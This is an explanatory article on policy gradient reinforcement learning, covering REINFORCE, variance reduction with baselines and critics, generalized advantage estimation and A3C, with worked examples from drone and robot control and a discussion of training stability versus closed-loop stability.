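# Policy gradient methods and PPO: training instability, limits on updates, and safety in control systems

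## What is a policy gradient method, and what does stability mean for one?

Policy gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for what followed, and the algorithm adjusts the program to make high scores more frequent. A policy gradient method directly adjusts the policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and the algorithm shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Engineers use these methods to train controllers for drones and walking robots, and AI developers use them to train language models.

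Policy gradient training often goes wrong. A policy may improve for a long time and then lose much of its skill, or the same program may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Whether such failures matter for the machine the policy ends up controlling is a separate question, but using the word "stability" for both tends to make them hard to distinguish.

### The learning loop

A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, is a simple example. The pilot's sticks set the desired rotation rates for roll, pitch and yaw, and a low-level controller adjusts the power of the motors many times a second to match those rates. Most drones use a PID controller for this, a classical formula that reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) replaced the formula with a trained neural network on a custom racing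 drone.

At each time step the controller receives a state, $s_t$. For this drone, the state is thirteen numbers: the error in rotation rate on each of the three axes, the three measured rates, the change in each rate since the previous step, and the four motor commands the controller last issued. The controller then outputs an action, $a_t$, a new set of four motor commands between 0 and 1. A simulator works out how the drone moves and returns the next state and a reward, $r_t$. Mysore and colleagues built the reward from three parts, each between 0 and 1. The first is high when the rate error is small, and is 0 when the error is 300 degrees per second or more. The second is high when the motor commands change little from step to step, and the third is high when motor power stays near 34 percent, the level at which the drone hovers. The reward is the geometric mean of the three, so accurate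 tracking cannot make up for very jerky commands.

The formal name for such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability law for the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

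This is why the drone's state should include the old motor commands. The smoothness reward compares new commands with old ones, so a network that doesn't receive the old ones lacks information it needs to earn that reward. Real sensors rarely measure the complete state, so *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) models drone stabilization as a partially observable MDP, in which the controller works from observations that may omit part of the state.

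A good action often pays off late, so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from a point in time onward:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this value for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, so 100 steps is two seconds of walking.

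Three further quantities compare situations and actions. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the controller first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 for the drone too. Since no single reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 100. If the drone is in a state with a value of 60, and one set of motor commands has an action value of 62, the advantage of those commands is 2, and training should make them more likely. Because the advantage is measured relative to the state's value, its average over the policy's choices is zero in every state, so even a drone that is certain to crash has some actions with an advantage of zero or more.

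### What the network outputs

A policy network turns a state into a probability distribution over actions. When the actions form a short list, the network gives each one a score $z_a$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A language model chooses its next word-piece the same way, from a list of many thousands.

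Motor commands are continuous, so a policy cannot list a probability for each one. Instead, the controller usually draws each command at random from a Gaussian, or bell curve. The network supplies the mean $\mu(s)$ and, in many designs, the spread $\sigma(s)$. The randomness lets training discover actions better than the current mean, and the size of the spread affects learning. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained legged robots with Soft Actor-Critic and compared starting values for the spread. A spread of 1 scattered the early actions almost evenly over the permitted range, while a spread of 0.15 kept the joints near their default pose and led to faster and more stable learning. After training, the controller no longer needs the noise and can use only the means, as the one tested in *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for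 Quadcopter* (2024) does.

Training then repeats one step. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the network and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy they define. The policy gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises that return fastest, and the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

with a learning rate $\alpha$ that sets the length of the step. The algorithm cannot compute the gradient exactly, because nobody has a formula for the expected return. It has to estimate the gradient from rollouts, batches of experience that it collects with the current policy.

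### Learning a policy or learning action values

The main alternative is a value-based method such as Q-learning, which estimates the action values $Q(s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest estimate. In a video game with six moves, that means comparing six estimates. For the drone, ten power levels for each of the four motors give 10,000 combinations, and ten levels are crude for smooth flight. A robot with twelve joints would have a trillion combinations at the same resolution. If power is not divided into levels, the controller would need to search a four-dimensional continuous space for the best action at every decision, and the network of Mysore and colleagues makes about 730 decisions a second on a small embedded processor. A policy network produces all four commands in a single pass. *Reinforcement learning for control*, a survey by Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), lists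 deep Q-networks as suitable for discrete actions only, and the main policy gradient algorithms as suitable for both discrete and continuous actions.

Some methods combine the two ideas, so the divide between them is not sharp. Mysore and colleagues contrast two kinds of algorithm in a second drone paper, *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic train a policy network to output actions with high estimated action values. The more standard policy gradient algorithms weight sampled actions by their advantage and restrain the change in the policy. Soft Actor-Critic is also off-policy, so it can reuse experience from older policies. The standard policy gradient algorithms are on-policy, which means they learn only from data collected by the current or a very recent policy and then discard it. This is wasteful, but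 tolerable when simulation makes new data easy to collect. On-policy training long gave better results in large simulations of legged robots, until Sabatini and colleagues adapted Soft Actor-Critic and matched the leading on-policy method on seven robot platforms, using reward functions that engineers had designed for the on-policy method. Continuous control is therefore a strong reason to learn a policy network, but a much weaker reason to learn it on-policy.

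### From REINFORCE to PPO

The line of on-policy methods starts with REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), which estimates the gradient from sampled returns alone. Actor-critic methods add a critic, a learned estimate of expected return used to evaluate the actions of the policy, or actor. Buşoniu and colleagues trace that structure back to 1983, before REINFORCE. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) limits how far one update may move the policy, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) aims to do the same with a simpler method called clipping.

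PPO and related methods are widely used in 2026. Sabatini and colleagues call PPO the de facto standard for training legged robots. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) puts a PPO-trained network on the flight controller of a drone that runs PX4, a common open-source autopilot. For language models, *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes policy gradient methods as the most common reinforcement learning algorithms in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. A strong competitor to PPO there is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and scores each answer against other answers to the same question. A critic for a language model is a second large network, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the resources it requires as a drawback of PPO.

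### Three properties called stability

Machine learning researchers who call PPO stable are usually describing its training, but a control engineer may take the word to mean something else.

One property is steady improvement within a training run. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed ways to measure this in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They test the policy at regular intervals, take the differences between successive scores to remove the upward trend, and compute the interquartile range of those differences, which is the width of the middle half of the values. They measure collapses with drawdown, a term from finance for the gap between the current score and the best score so far. A run that climbs to 80 and then falls to 30 has a drawdown of 50, even if it fell smoothly.

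Stability can also mean agreement between runs. Researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a run, and compare the outcomes. Chan and colleagues measure both the spread across runs and the average result of the worst ones. They warn that scores often cluster at two levels, near the starting performance and near the final plateau, so an average may not describe any actual run. In their tests, the algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these measures to compare reward functions for agents that defend computer networks. Here, "training stability" will mean both steady improvement and agreement between runs.

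In control engineering, closed-loop stability describes how a machine behaves under a fixed controller, where the loop runs from sensors to controller to motors and back. Buşoniu and colleagues describe two requirements. Containment means that a system that starts within some distance $\delta$ of its target stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it from then on. Asymptotic stability also requires the system to settle at the target eventually. If a gust throws the drone's roll rate off by 20 degrees per second and the drone ends up in a permanent wobble of 5 degrees per second, it meets the first requirement but fails the second. For systems with randomness, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, use mean square stability, which requires the expected squared distance from the target to shrink to zero from every starting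 state within some radius. They still consider it challenging to ensure this property without a mathematical model of the machine. They note that much of the existing theory bounds the rewards of a learned policy or the convergence of the learning process, but doesn't establish whether the machine's state converges.

High reward does not guarantee closed-loop stability. Chan and colleagues also measure how much a finished policy's score varies between rollouts, but this is not a measure of closed-loop stability either, since a drone that wobbles in the same way on every flight would do very well on it. Even when training finds the best possible policy, discounting can make that policy unstable. Suppose a machine's deviation $x$ from its target doubles at every step unless a correction $u$ counteracts it, so that $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$, and the penalty at each step is $x^2 + u^2$. With a discount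 factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the best possible policy shrinks the deviation to 42 percent of its size at each step. With a discount factor of 0.2, the best possible policy lets the deviation grow by 38 percent per step, because later penalties hardly count. The threshold is $\gamma = 1/3$. Practical discount factors are far higher, but the threshold depends on the machine, and Buşoniu and colleagues cite a general analysis showing that discounted optimal control can be unstable unless $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

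Stable training, then, does not guarantee a stable machine. The harder question, and the main one from here on, is how far unstable training causes closed-loop instability.

### Frozen weights

Most controllers do not keep learning after deployment. When training ends, Mysore and colleagues freeze the network, compile it to a 12-kilobyte program and load it onto the drone's flight controller as part of the firmware. The humanoid in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* likewise runs an exported copy of its policy, with no further training on the hardware. A performance collapse is a large fall in return from which a policy recovers slowly or never. It happens during training, so a drone with frozen weights cannot undergo one in the air. Collapses usually happen in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time.

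Instability during training can still affect a deployed drone through the choice of weights. An engineer has to pick one snapshot of the network from one run, and Chan and colleagues point out that the more the scores swing, the more snapshots the engineer has to test to find a good one. If those tests run in simulation and miss a defect, the drone ships with it and keeps it until someone replaces the network.

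If a robot keeps learning after deployment, its weights are not frozen, so a bad update would change its controller while it is moving. Researchers have trained walking policies directly on hardware in experiments, and Sabatini and colleagues describe online learning on real robots as a long-term objective of their field.

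## How does REINFORCE estimate a gradient, and why is the estimate noisy?

A drone's return depends on the weights of its policy network through a long chain of motor commands and physical reactions, which the algorithm can observe but not differentiate. REINFORCE instead runs the policy, records its actions, and changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return that came with it. These changes follow the true gradient on average, but the estimate from a single episode can be badly wrong.

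### From returns to a gradient

Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the complete record of states and actions in one episode. Write $P_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the current weights and $R(\tau)$ for its discounted return. The expected return is a weighted sum over all possible trajectories:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$$

The return of a given trajectory does not depend on the weights. Only its probability does, so

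$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$$

Sampling cannot estimate this sum as it stands, because the probabilities have disappeared as weights and the expression is no longer an average. The log-derivative identity brings them back. The derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$, so $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, and therefore

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau) \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

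This is an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. The remaining difficulty is that $P_\theta(\tau)$ includes the behavior of the drone and the air around it:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the transition probabilities do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms survive. The REINFORCE estimate from one episode is then

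$$\hat{g} = R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a neural network, computes every term in the sum. The algorithm needs no model of the aerodynamics, and the reward can have sudden jumps, such as a drop to zero in a crash.

The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, called the score of the action, points in the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) called it the "characteristic eligibility", and the name REINFORCE comes partly from that term. Williams proved that the average update lies along the gradient of expected reward. The paper mostly covers tasks in which a reward immediately follows each action, but it extends the proof to episodes with a single reward at the end.

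In that episodic form, every action receives the same credit, including actions taken after the important events were over. Williams found it especially slow to learn. When rewards arrive throughout the episode, there is a better option, which Williams outlined without working out the details. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the estimate can leave them out. This does not change the average, because the score has a mean of zero in every state:

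$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

By step $t$ the earlier rewards are fixed numbers, and a fixed number times something with a mean of zero still has a mean of zero. Removing them gives the reward-to-go form, in which $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward:

$$\hat{g} = \sum_t \gamma^t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) R_t$$

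Most implementations drop the factor $\gamma^t$ so that late steps count as much as early ones. Their updates then no longer strictly follow the gradient of $J$.

### The policy gradient theorem

In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a more general form of the result, the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) Q^\pi(s,a)$$

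Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. Surprisingly, the formula has no term for the gradient of $d^\pi$, even though a drone with slightly different motor commands will pass through different states.

The proof shows why that effect needs no separate term. The value of a state is the average of its action values, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) Q^\pi(s,a)$. By the product rule, its gradient has one part from the change in the action probabilities and another from the change in the action values. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The reward and the transition probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the action value is the discounted expected gradient of the next state's value. Expanding that gradient repeatedly in the same way leaves a sum over all the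 states the policy may reach, where each state contributes only the part from the change in action probabilities. $Q^\pi$ already accounts for the consequences of reaching different states, because it includes all the expected rewards that follow an action.

REINFORCE follows from the policy gradient theorem if we multiply and divide each term by $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ and replace $Q^\pi$ with the observed return. The division corrects for the policy sampling its preferred actions more often. The theorem also allows a learned estimate of $Q^\pi$ under conditions that Sutton and colleagues specify, which provides a basis for actor-critic methods.

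### Two actions and a baseline

A problem with two actions shows how noisy the estimate can be. In each episode, the policy makes one choice between action A, which has a reward of 11, and action B, which has a reward of 10. The policy has a single weight, the logit $z$, and chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 0$ both actions have probability 0.5.

The score is $1 - p$ when the policy picks A and $-p$ when it picks B, so at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.5 or −0.5. A sample of A gives a gradient estimate of $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, and a sample of B gives $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$. The mean is 0.25, which equals the true gradient, since the expected reward is $10 + p$ and its slope with respect to the policy parameter is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. But the standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the mean. It takes $21^2 = 441$ samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean, and even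 then the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in six.

This happens because both rewards are positive, so each update makes the sampled action more likely, and A gains only because its updates are slightly larger. Williams described this as a biased random walk. The problem gets harder if chance drives the probability of A down to 0.1, because the mean gradient shrinks to 0.09 and the number of samples needed rises to about 1,320.

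The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. With $b = 10.5$, a sample of A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and a sample of B gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. Every sample now equals the true gradient, and one is enough. The mean did not move, and it never will as long as the baseline does not depend on the chosen action:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) b(s) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \nabla 1 = 0$$

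Any baseline between 10 and 11 makes both samples push toward A, though not equally hard. The average reward is the obvious choice, but it is not always the quietest. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the constant baseline with the lowest variance, an average of the returns weighted by the squared length of the score:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \lVert \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) \rVert^2\right]}$$

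When A has a probability of 0.1, the average reward is 10.1 but $b^*$ is 10.9. Using $b^*$ as the baseline removes all the noise. Using the average reward leaves some noise, but only about seven samples are needed, compared with 1,320 without a baseline, so most of the benefit comes from having a sensible baseline at all. In early simulations that Williams cites, the minimum-variance baseline led to only slightly faster learning than the average reward.

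In a task with many states, the usual baseline is the value $V^\pi(s)$. Subtracting it makes the weight on each score an estimate of the advantage. This value is unknown, so the algorithm has to learn an estimate of it, called a critic.

### Longer episodes

If an episode instead consists of 100 such choices, all governed by the same logit, with no discounting or baseline, the total reward is around 1,050. Plain REINFORCE multiplies this total by the sum of 100 scores, each 0.5 or −0.5. The true gradient grows 100-fold to 25, but the standard deviation of a single-episode estimate grows 1,000-fold to about 5,250. The standard error therefore falls to the size of the true gradient only after about 44,100 episodes, or 4.4 million choices.

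Reward-to-go reduces this to about 14,900 episodes. Adding a baseline of 10.5 for each remaining choice lowers the standard deviation to about 18, so a single episode is enough. Most of the noise came from reward that the policy would have received regardless of its actions.

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) gives a general upper bound for REINFORCE without a baseline. For $N$ episodes of $T$ steps, with rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, it is

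$$\text{Var}(\hat{g}) \le \frac{T \kappa R_{\max}^2 (1-\gamma^T)^2}{N(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\kappa$ limits the average squared length of the score. One factor of $T$ comes from adding up $T$ scores. The rest of the growth comes from the size of the return. Without discounting the return can grow in proportion to $T$, so the bound grows with $T^3$, as in the example. With discounting the return has a ceiling, and the bound grows only linearly. The corresponding bound for reward-to-go stays finite however long the episode lasts. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about ten times lower than the REINFORCE bound for episodes of 1,000 steps, and a hundred times lower for 10,000 steps. These are worst-case limits, so real variance can be much smaller.

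In a control task, the noise can grow much faster than $T^3$. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For linear systems, they proved that this ratio can grow exponentially with episode length if the current policy leaves the closed loop unstable. A deviation that grows at every step can make the return very large, and this can make the gradient estimate noisy because the return multiplies every score.

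High variance seems to be a danger beyond the stability threshold more than near it. In *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator*, Preiss, Arnold and colleagues (2019) measured the variance for controllers increasingly close to instability and found that it rose only moderately. But their episodes lasted just ten steps, which gives a slow divergence little time to build up.

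### Narrow policies

For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the score with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

A typical action lies about $\sigma$ from the mean, so a typical score has magnitude about $1/\sigma$. Cutting $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 makes scores ten times larger and the variance bound a hundred times larger.

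The REINFORCE estimate gets noisier as the spread of motor commands shrinks, just as a slope is harder to estimate from points that lie close together. Nearby commands lead to almost the same return, but gusts and different starting positions still change the return by as much as before. The estimate divides those unrelated changes by a very small distance. Sabatini and colleagues got fast learning from a spread of 0.15 with Soft Actor-Critic, but that method differentiates its learned action values instead of multiplying returns by scores, so their result doesn't contradict this.

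Successful training tends to narrow the policy, since random deviations from a good action reduce reward. In the simplest system that Han and Yang analyze, which is linear and lasts one step, the noise-to-signal ratio is proportional to $\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2$ when the spread of starting states, $\sigma_0$, is much larger than the policy's spread, $\sigma$. Halving $\sigma$ then quadruples the ratio. The best policy in this kind of system has no spread, so the ratio can grow without limit as training approaches it. In their experiments, exact gradients brought the policy close to that optimum, but sampled gradients often failed to converge. They conclude that the growing noise can trigger policy collapse. Their exact results are for plain REINFORCE on linear and polynomial systems. For neural networks they have only an upper bound on the variance, so this explanation of late collapses is plausible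 there but not demonstrated.

A gradient estimate with lower variance does not always lead to faster learning. Preiss and colleagues found that variance was lowest at an intermediate amount of action noise, because less noise makes the scores larger and more noise makes the returns erratic. They then trained policies that started as the optimal controller plus random errors, which were large enough to bring the system near the edge of stability. In these tests, larger action noise led to faster learning at every level of outside disturbance they tried. This may partly be because noisy actions push the system into a wider range of states, which also makes the true gradient larger. With very little action noise and strong disturbances, training became unstable and results differed widely between seeds.

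### Why each batch serves for one step

REINFORCE discards each batch after a single update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that running many simulations in parallel speeds up data collection but does not let REINFORCE reuse a batch.

REINFORCE estimates the gradient by averaging over samples from the current policy, so a batch collected before an update no longer gives a correct estimate afterward. Suppose that in the two-action problem a batch contains equal numbers of A and B, collected at $p = 0.5$, and updates have since raised $p$ to 0.8. The true gradient is now $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Without a baseline, each old sample of A gives $11 \times 0.2 = 2.2$ and each old sample of B gives $10 \times (-0.8) = -8$. Their average is −2.9, so the next step would make the better action less likely. Repeated small steps on this batch would settle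 at $p = 11/21 \approx 0.52$, although the best policy always chooses A.

A baseline of 10.5 restores the right sign here, but the estimate is 0.25 instead of 0.16. The proof that baselines don't change the mean no longer applies, because it assumes that the actions come from the policy whose score appears in the formula. With data from an older policy, the choice of baseline affects both the direction of the average update and its noise.

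The correction is to weight each sample by the probability ratio, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The ratio is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for A and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for B, so the average becomes $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 2.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times (-8) = 0.16$, which is exact. PPO uses the same ratio to take several steps on one batch, though it too discards the data once the policy has moved away, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains.

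### When plain REINFORCE is enough

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in bandit problems, where each episode is a single choice as in the example above, REINFORCE almost surely converges to the best policy with any constant learning rate. Williams had expected that, without a good baseline, the random walk would sometimes settle permanently on the worse action. *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, by Robertson, Chu and colleagues, extends the convergence result to decision problems with many steps and a fixed time limit. The proof relies on the policy trying every action infinitely often, so it never stops trying the best one.

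These statements describe the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. With a learning rate of 10 and no baseline, a single unlucky first draw of B moves the logit from 0 to −50, which leaves A with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The policy will eventually try A again, but the expected wait is far longer than any practical training run.

Experiments suggest that methods relying on whole-episode returns do best on short tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared standard PPO with five variants that replaced its critic with a simpler baseline or none, on five simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. The variants used whole-episode returns, as REINFORCE does, but kept PPO's clipping and its four passes over each batch. They matched or beat PPO only on CartPole, a short task in which a cart balances a pole. That result is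 uncertain, because PPO often reached the maximum score there and then collapsed, and de Oliveira and colleagues had not tuned it to prevent this.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, none of the variants learned without discounting. The researchers attribute this to HalfCheetah episodes never ending early. In the other tasks, an episode can stop early, so the total reward helps separate good attempts from bad ones, while on HalfCheetah the effect of any one action is hard to detect in the return of a full-length run.

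## How does a critic trade variance for bias?

A whole-episode return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of everything that happened afterward. A critic lets the algorithm score an action after a single step, by comparing the reward plus the estimated value of the next state with the estimated value of the state before it. This score is much less noisy, but it contains the critic's errors, and collecting more data with the same critic does not remove them.

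### The temporal-difference error

The critic, $V(s)$, is usually a second network. When action $a_t$ earns reward $r_t$ and leads to state $s_{t+1}$, the temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic's estimate for the drone's current state is 60. The next motor commands earn a reward of 0.9 and lead to a state with an estimate of 61. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD error is $0.9 + 60.39 - 60 = 1.29$. The step went better than the critic predicted, so the update makes those commands more likely.

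If the critic is exact, the average TD error of an action equals its advantage, because the reward plus the discounted value of the next state averages to $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The remaining noise comes from a single step.

The TD error can also train the critic, by moving $V(s_t)$ toward the target $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. This is called bootstrapping because the target contains one of the critic's own estimates. A critic can instead learn from complete returns. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained their critic this way in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, and noticed no difference in performance when they tried partly bootstrapped targets.

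An inexact critic can bias the gradient when its errors differ between the states that competing actions lead to. Suppose the drone can correct a roll now or wait, and both choices earn the same immediate reward. Correcting leads to a state worth 62 and waiting to one worth 60, but the critic estimates them at 59 and 60. With those estimates, the one-step scores wrongly rank waiting higher, however many samples are averaged. An equal error in both states would not affect the ranking, because it would shift both scores by the same amount, as a baseline does.

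Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because more samples reduce variance, but even with unlimited data a biased algorithm may fail to converge or may settle on a policy that is not even a local optimum.

### n-step returns and GAE

The algorithm can rely less on the critic by counting more real rewards before it uses an estimate. The n-step advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

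A larger $n$ in the $n$-step advantage estimate usually means less bias, because the discount shrinks the critic's final value estimate, and more variance, because more random rewards enter the sum. The advantage estimate also equals a discounted sum of TD errors, $\delta_t + \gamma \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \delta_{t+n-1}$, because the intermediate value estimates cancel.

Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, averages the estimates for every $n$ instead of choosing one. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the weights fall as $n$ grows:

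$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} \hat{A}_t^{(n)} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$$

The second form follows because $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate longer than $l$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. Schulman and colleagues, who credit the formula to papers from 1998 and 2009, analyzed it more generally and showed that the method works with large neural networks.

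At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, so the advantage is the single TD error $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the full observed return minus $V(s_t)$, as in REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline, and this estimate is unbiased even if the critic is inaccurate.

Take an episode of three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 10, after which it ends. The critic's estimates for the three states are 6, 5 and 7, and $\gamma = 1$. The value after the end is zero, so the TD errors are

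$$\delta_0 = 0 + 5 - 6 = -1, \qquad \delta_1 = 0 + 7 - 5 = 2, \qquad \delta_2 = 10 + 0 - 7 = 3$$

The advantage of the first action is $-1 + 2\lambda + 3\lambda^2$:

| $\lambda$ | Weights on the three errors | Advantage of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 1, 0.95, 0.9025 | about 3.61 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

The advantage estimate for the first action changes sign at $\lambda = 1/3$, so with the same data and critic, the update makes that action less likely below this value and more likely above it. If the critic is exact and the task has no randomness after each action, the estimate of −1 at $\lambda = 0$ is correct, and the later actions deserve the credit for the 10. If the second state is worth 9 and the critic's estimate of 5 is wrong, the first action was good and the update with $\lambda = 0$ wrongly makes it less likely.

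Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the influence of distant events, but they add different biases. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes the algorithm undervalue late rewards even when the critic is perfect, while a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate. This probably explains why Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was lower than the best $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on a TD error falls to about a third within 17 steps, compared with more than 100 steps when $\lambda = 1$.

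In their experiments, values of $\lambda$ just below 1 generally worked best. On a cart-pole task, results averaged over 21 seeds were best with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot, results averaged over nine seeds were best between 0.96 and 0.99. The robot learned a fast, smooth gait from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. The one-step estimate at $\lambda = 0$ had too much bias and performed poorly. But when the same robot had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. Sabatini and colleagues used 0.95 for the PPO runs in their legged-robot comparison.

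### A3C and A2C

Successive moments of an episode are very similar, so an actor-critic neural network that learns from them in order receives a long run of nearly identical updates. Deep Q-networks avoid this problem by sampling at random from a replay buffer of past experience, but on-policy methods cannot use the buffer because its data comes from old policies.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which runs many copies of the task at once. Each worker acts in its own copy for a short segment and computes n-step advantages. The last action in the segment gets a one-step estimate, the action before it a two-step estimate, and so on. The worker then applies its gradient to shared weights without waiting for the others. The workers are usually in different parts of the task, so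 their combined updates are more varied. A3C also rewards the policy for entropy, a measure of its randomness, to keep it from settling too early on one action.

On 57 Atari games, A3C with a recurrent network reached a mean score of 623 percent, on a scale where 100 percent is human performance, after four days on 16 processor cores. The best earlier method in the comparison reached a mean of 464 percent after eight days on a graphics processor. That method had a higher median score, 128 percent against A3C's 113, so A3C's lead in the mean came from very high scores on some games.

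Mnih and colleagues also tested A3C's stability by training it on five games, using 50 random learning rates and sets of starting weights for each. Hardly any run with a learning rate in the good range scored zero, and they concluded from this that A3C does not collapse once it is learning. But their scatter plots show only one score per run, so they would not show whether a run's score fell and then recovered.

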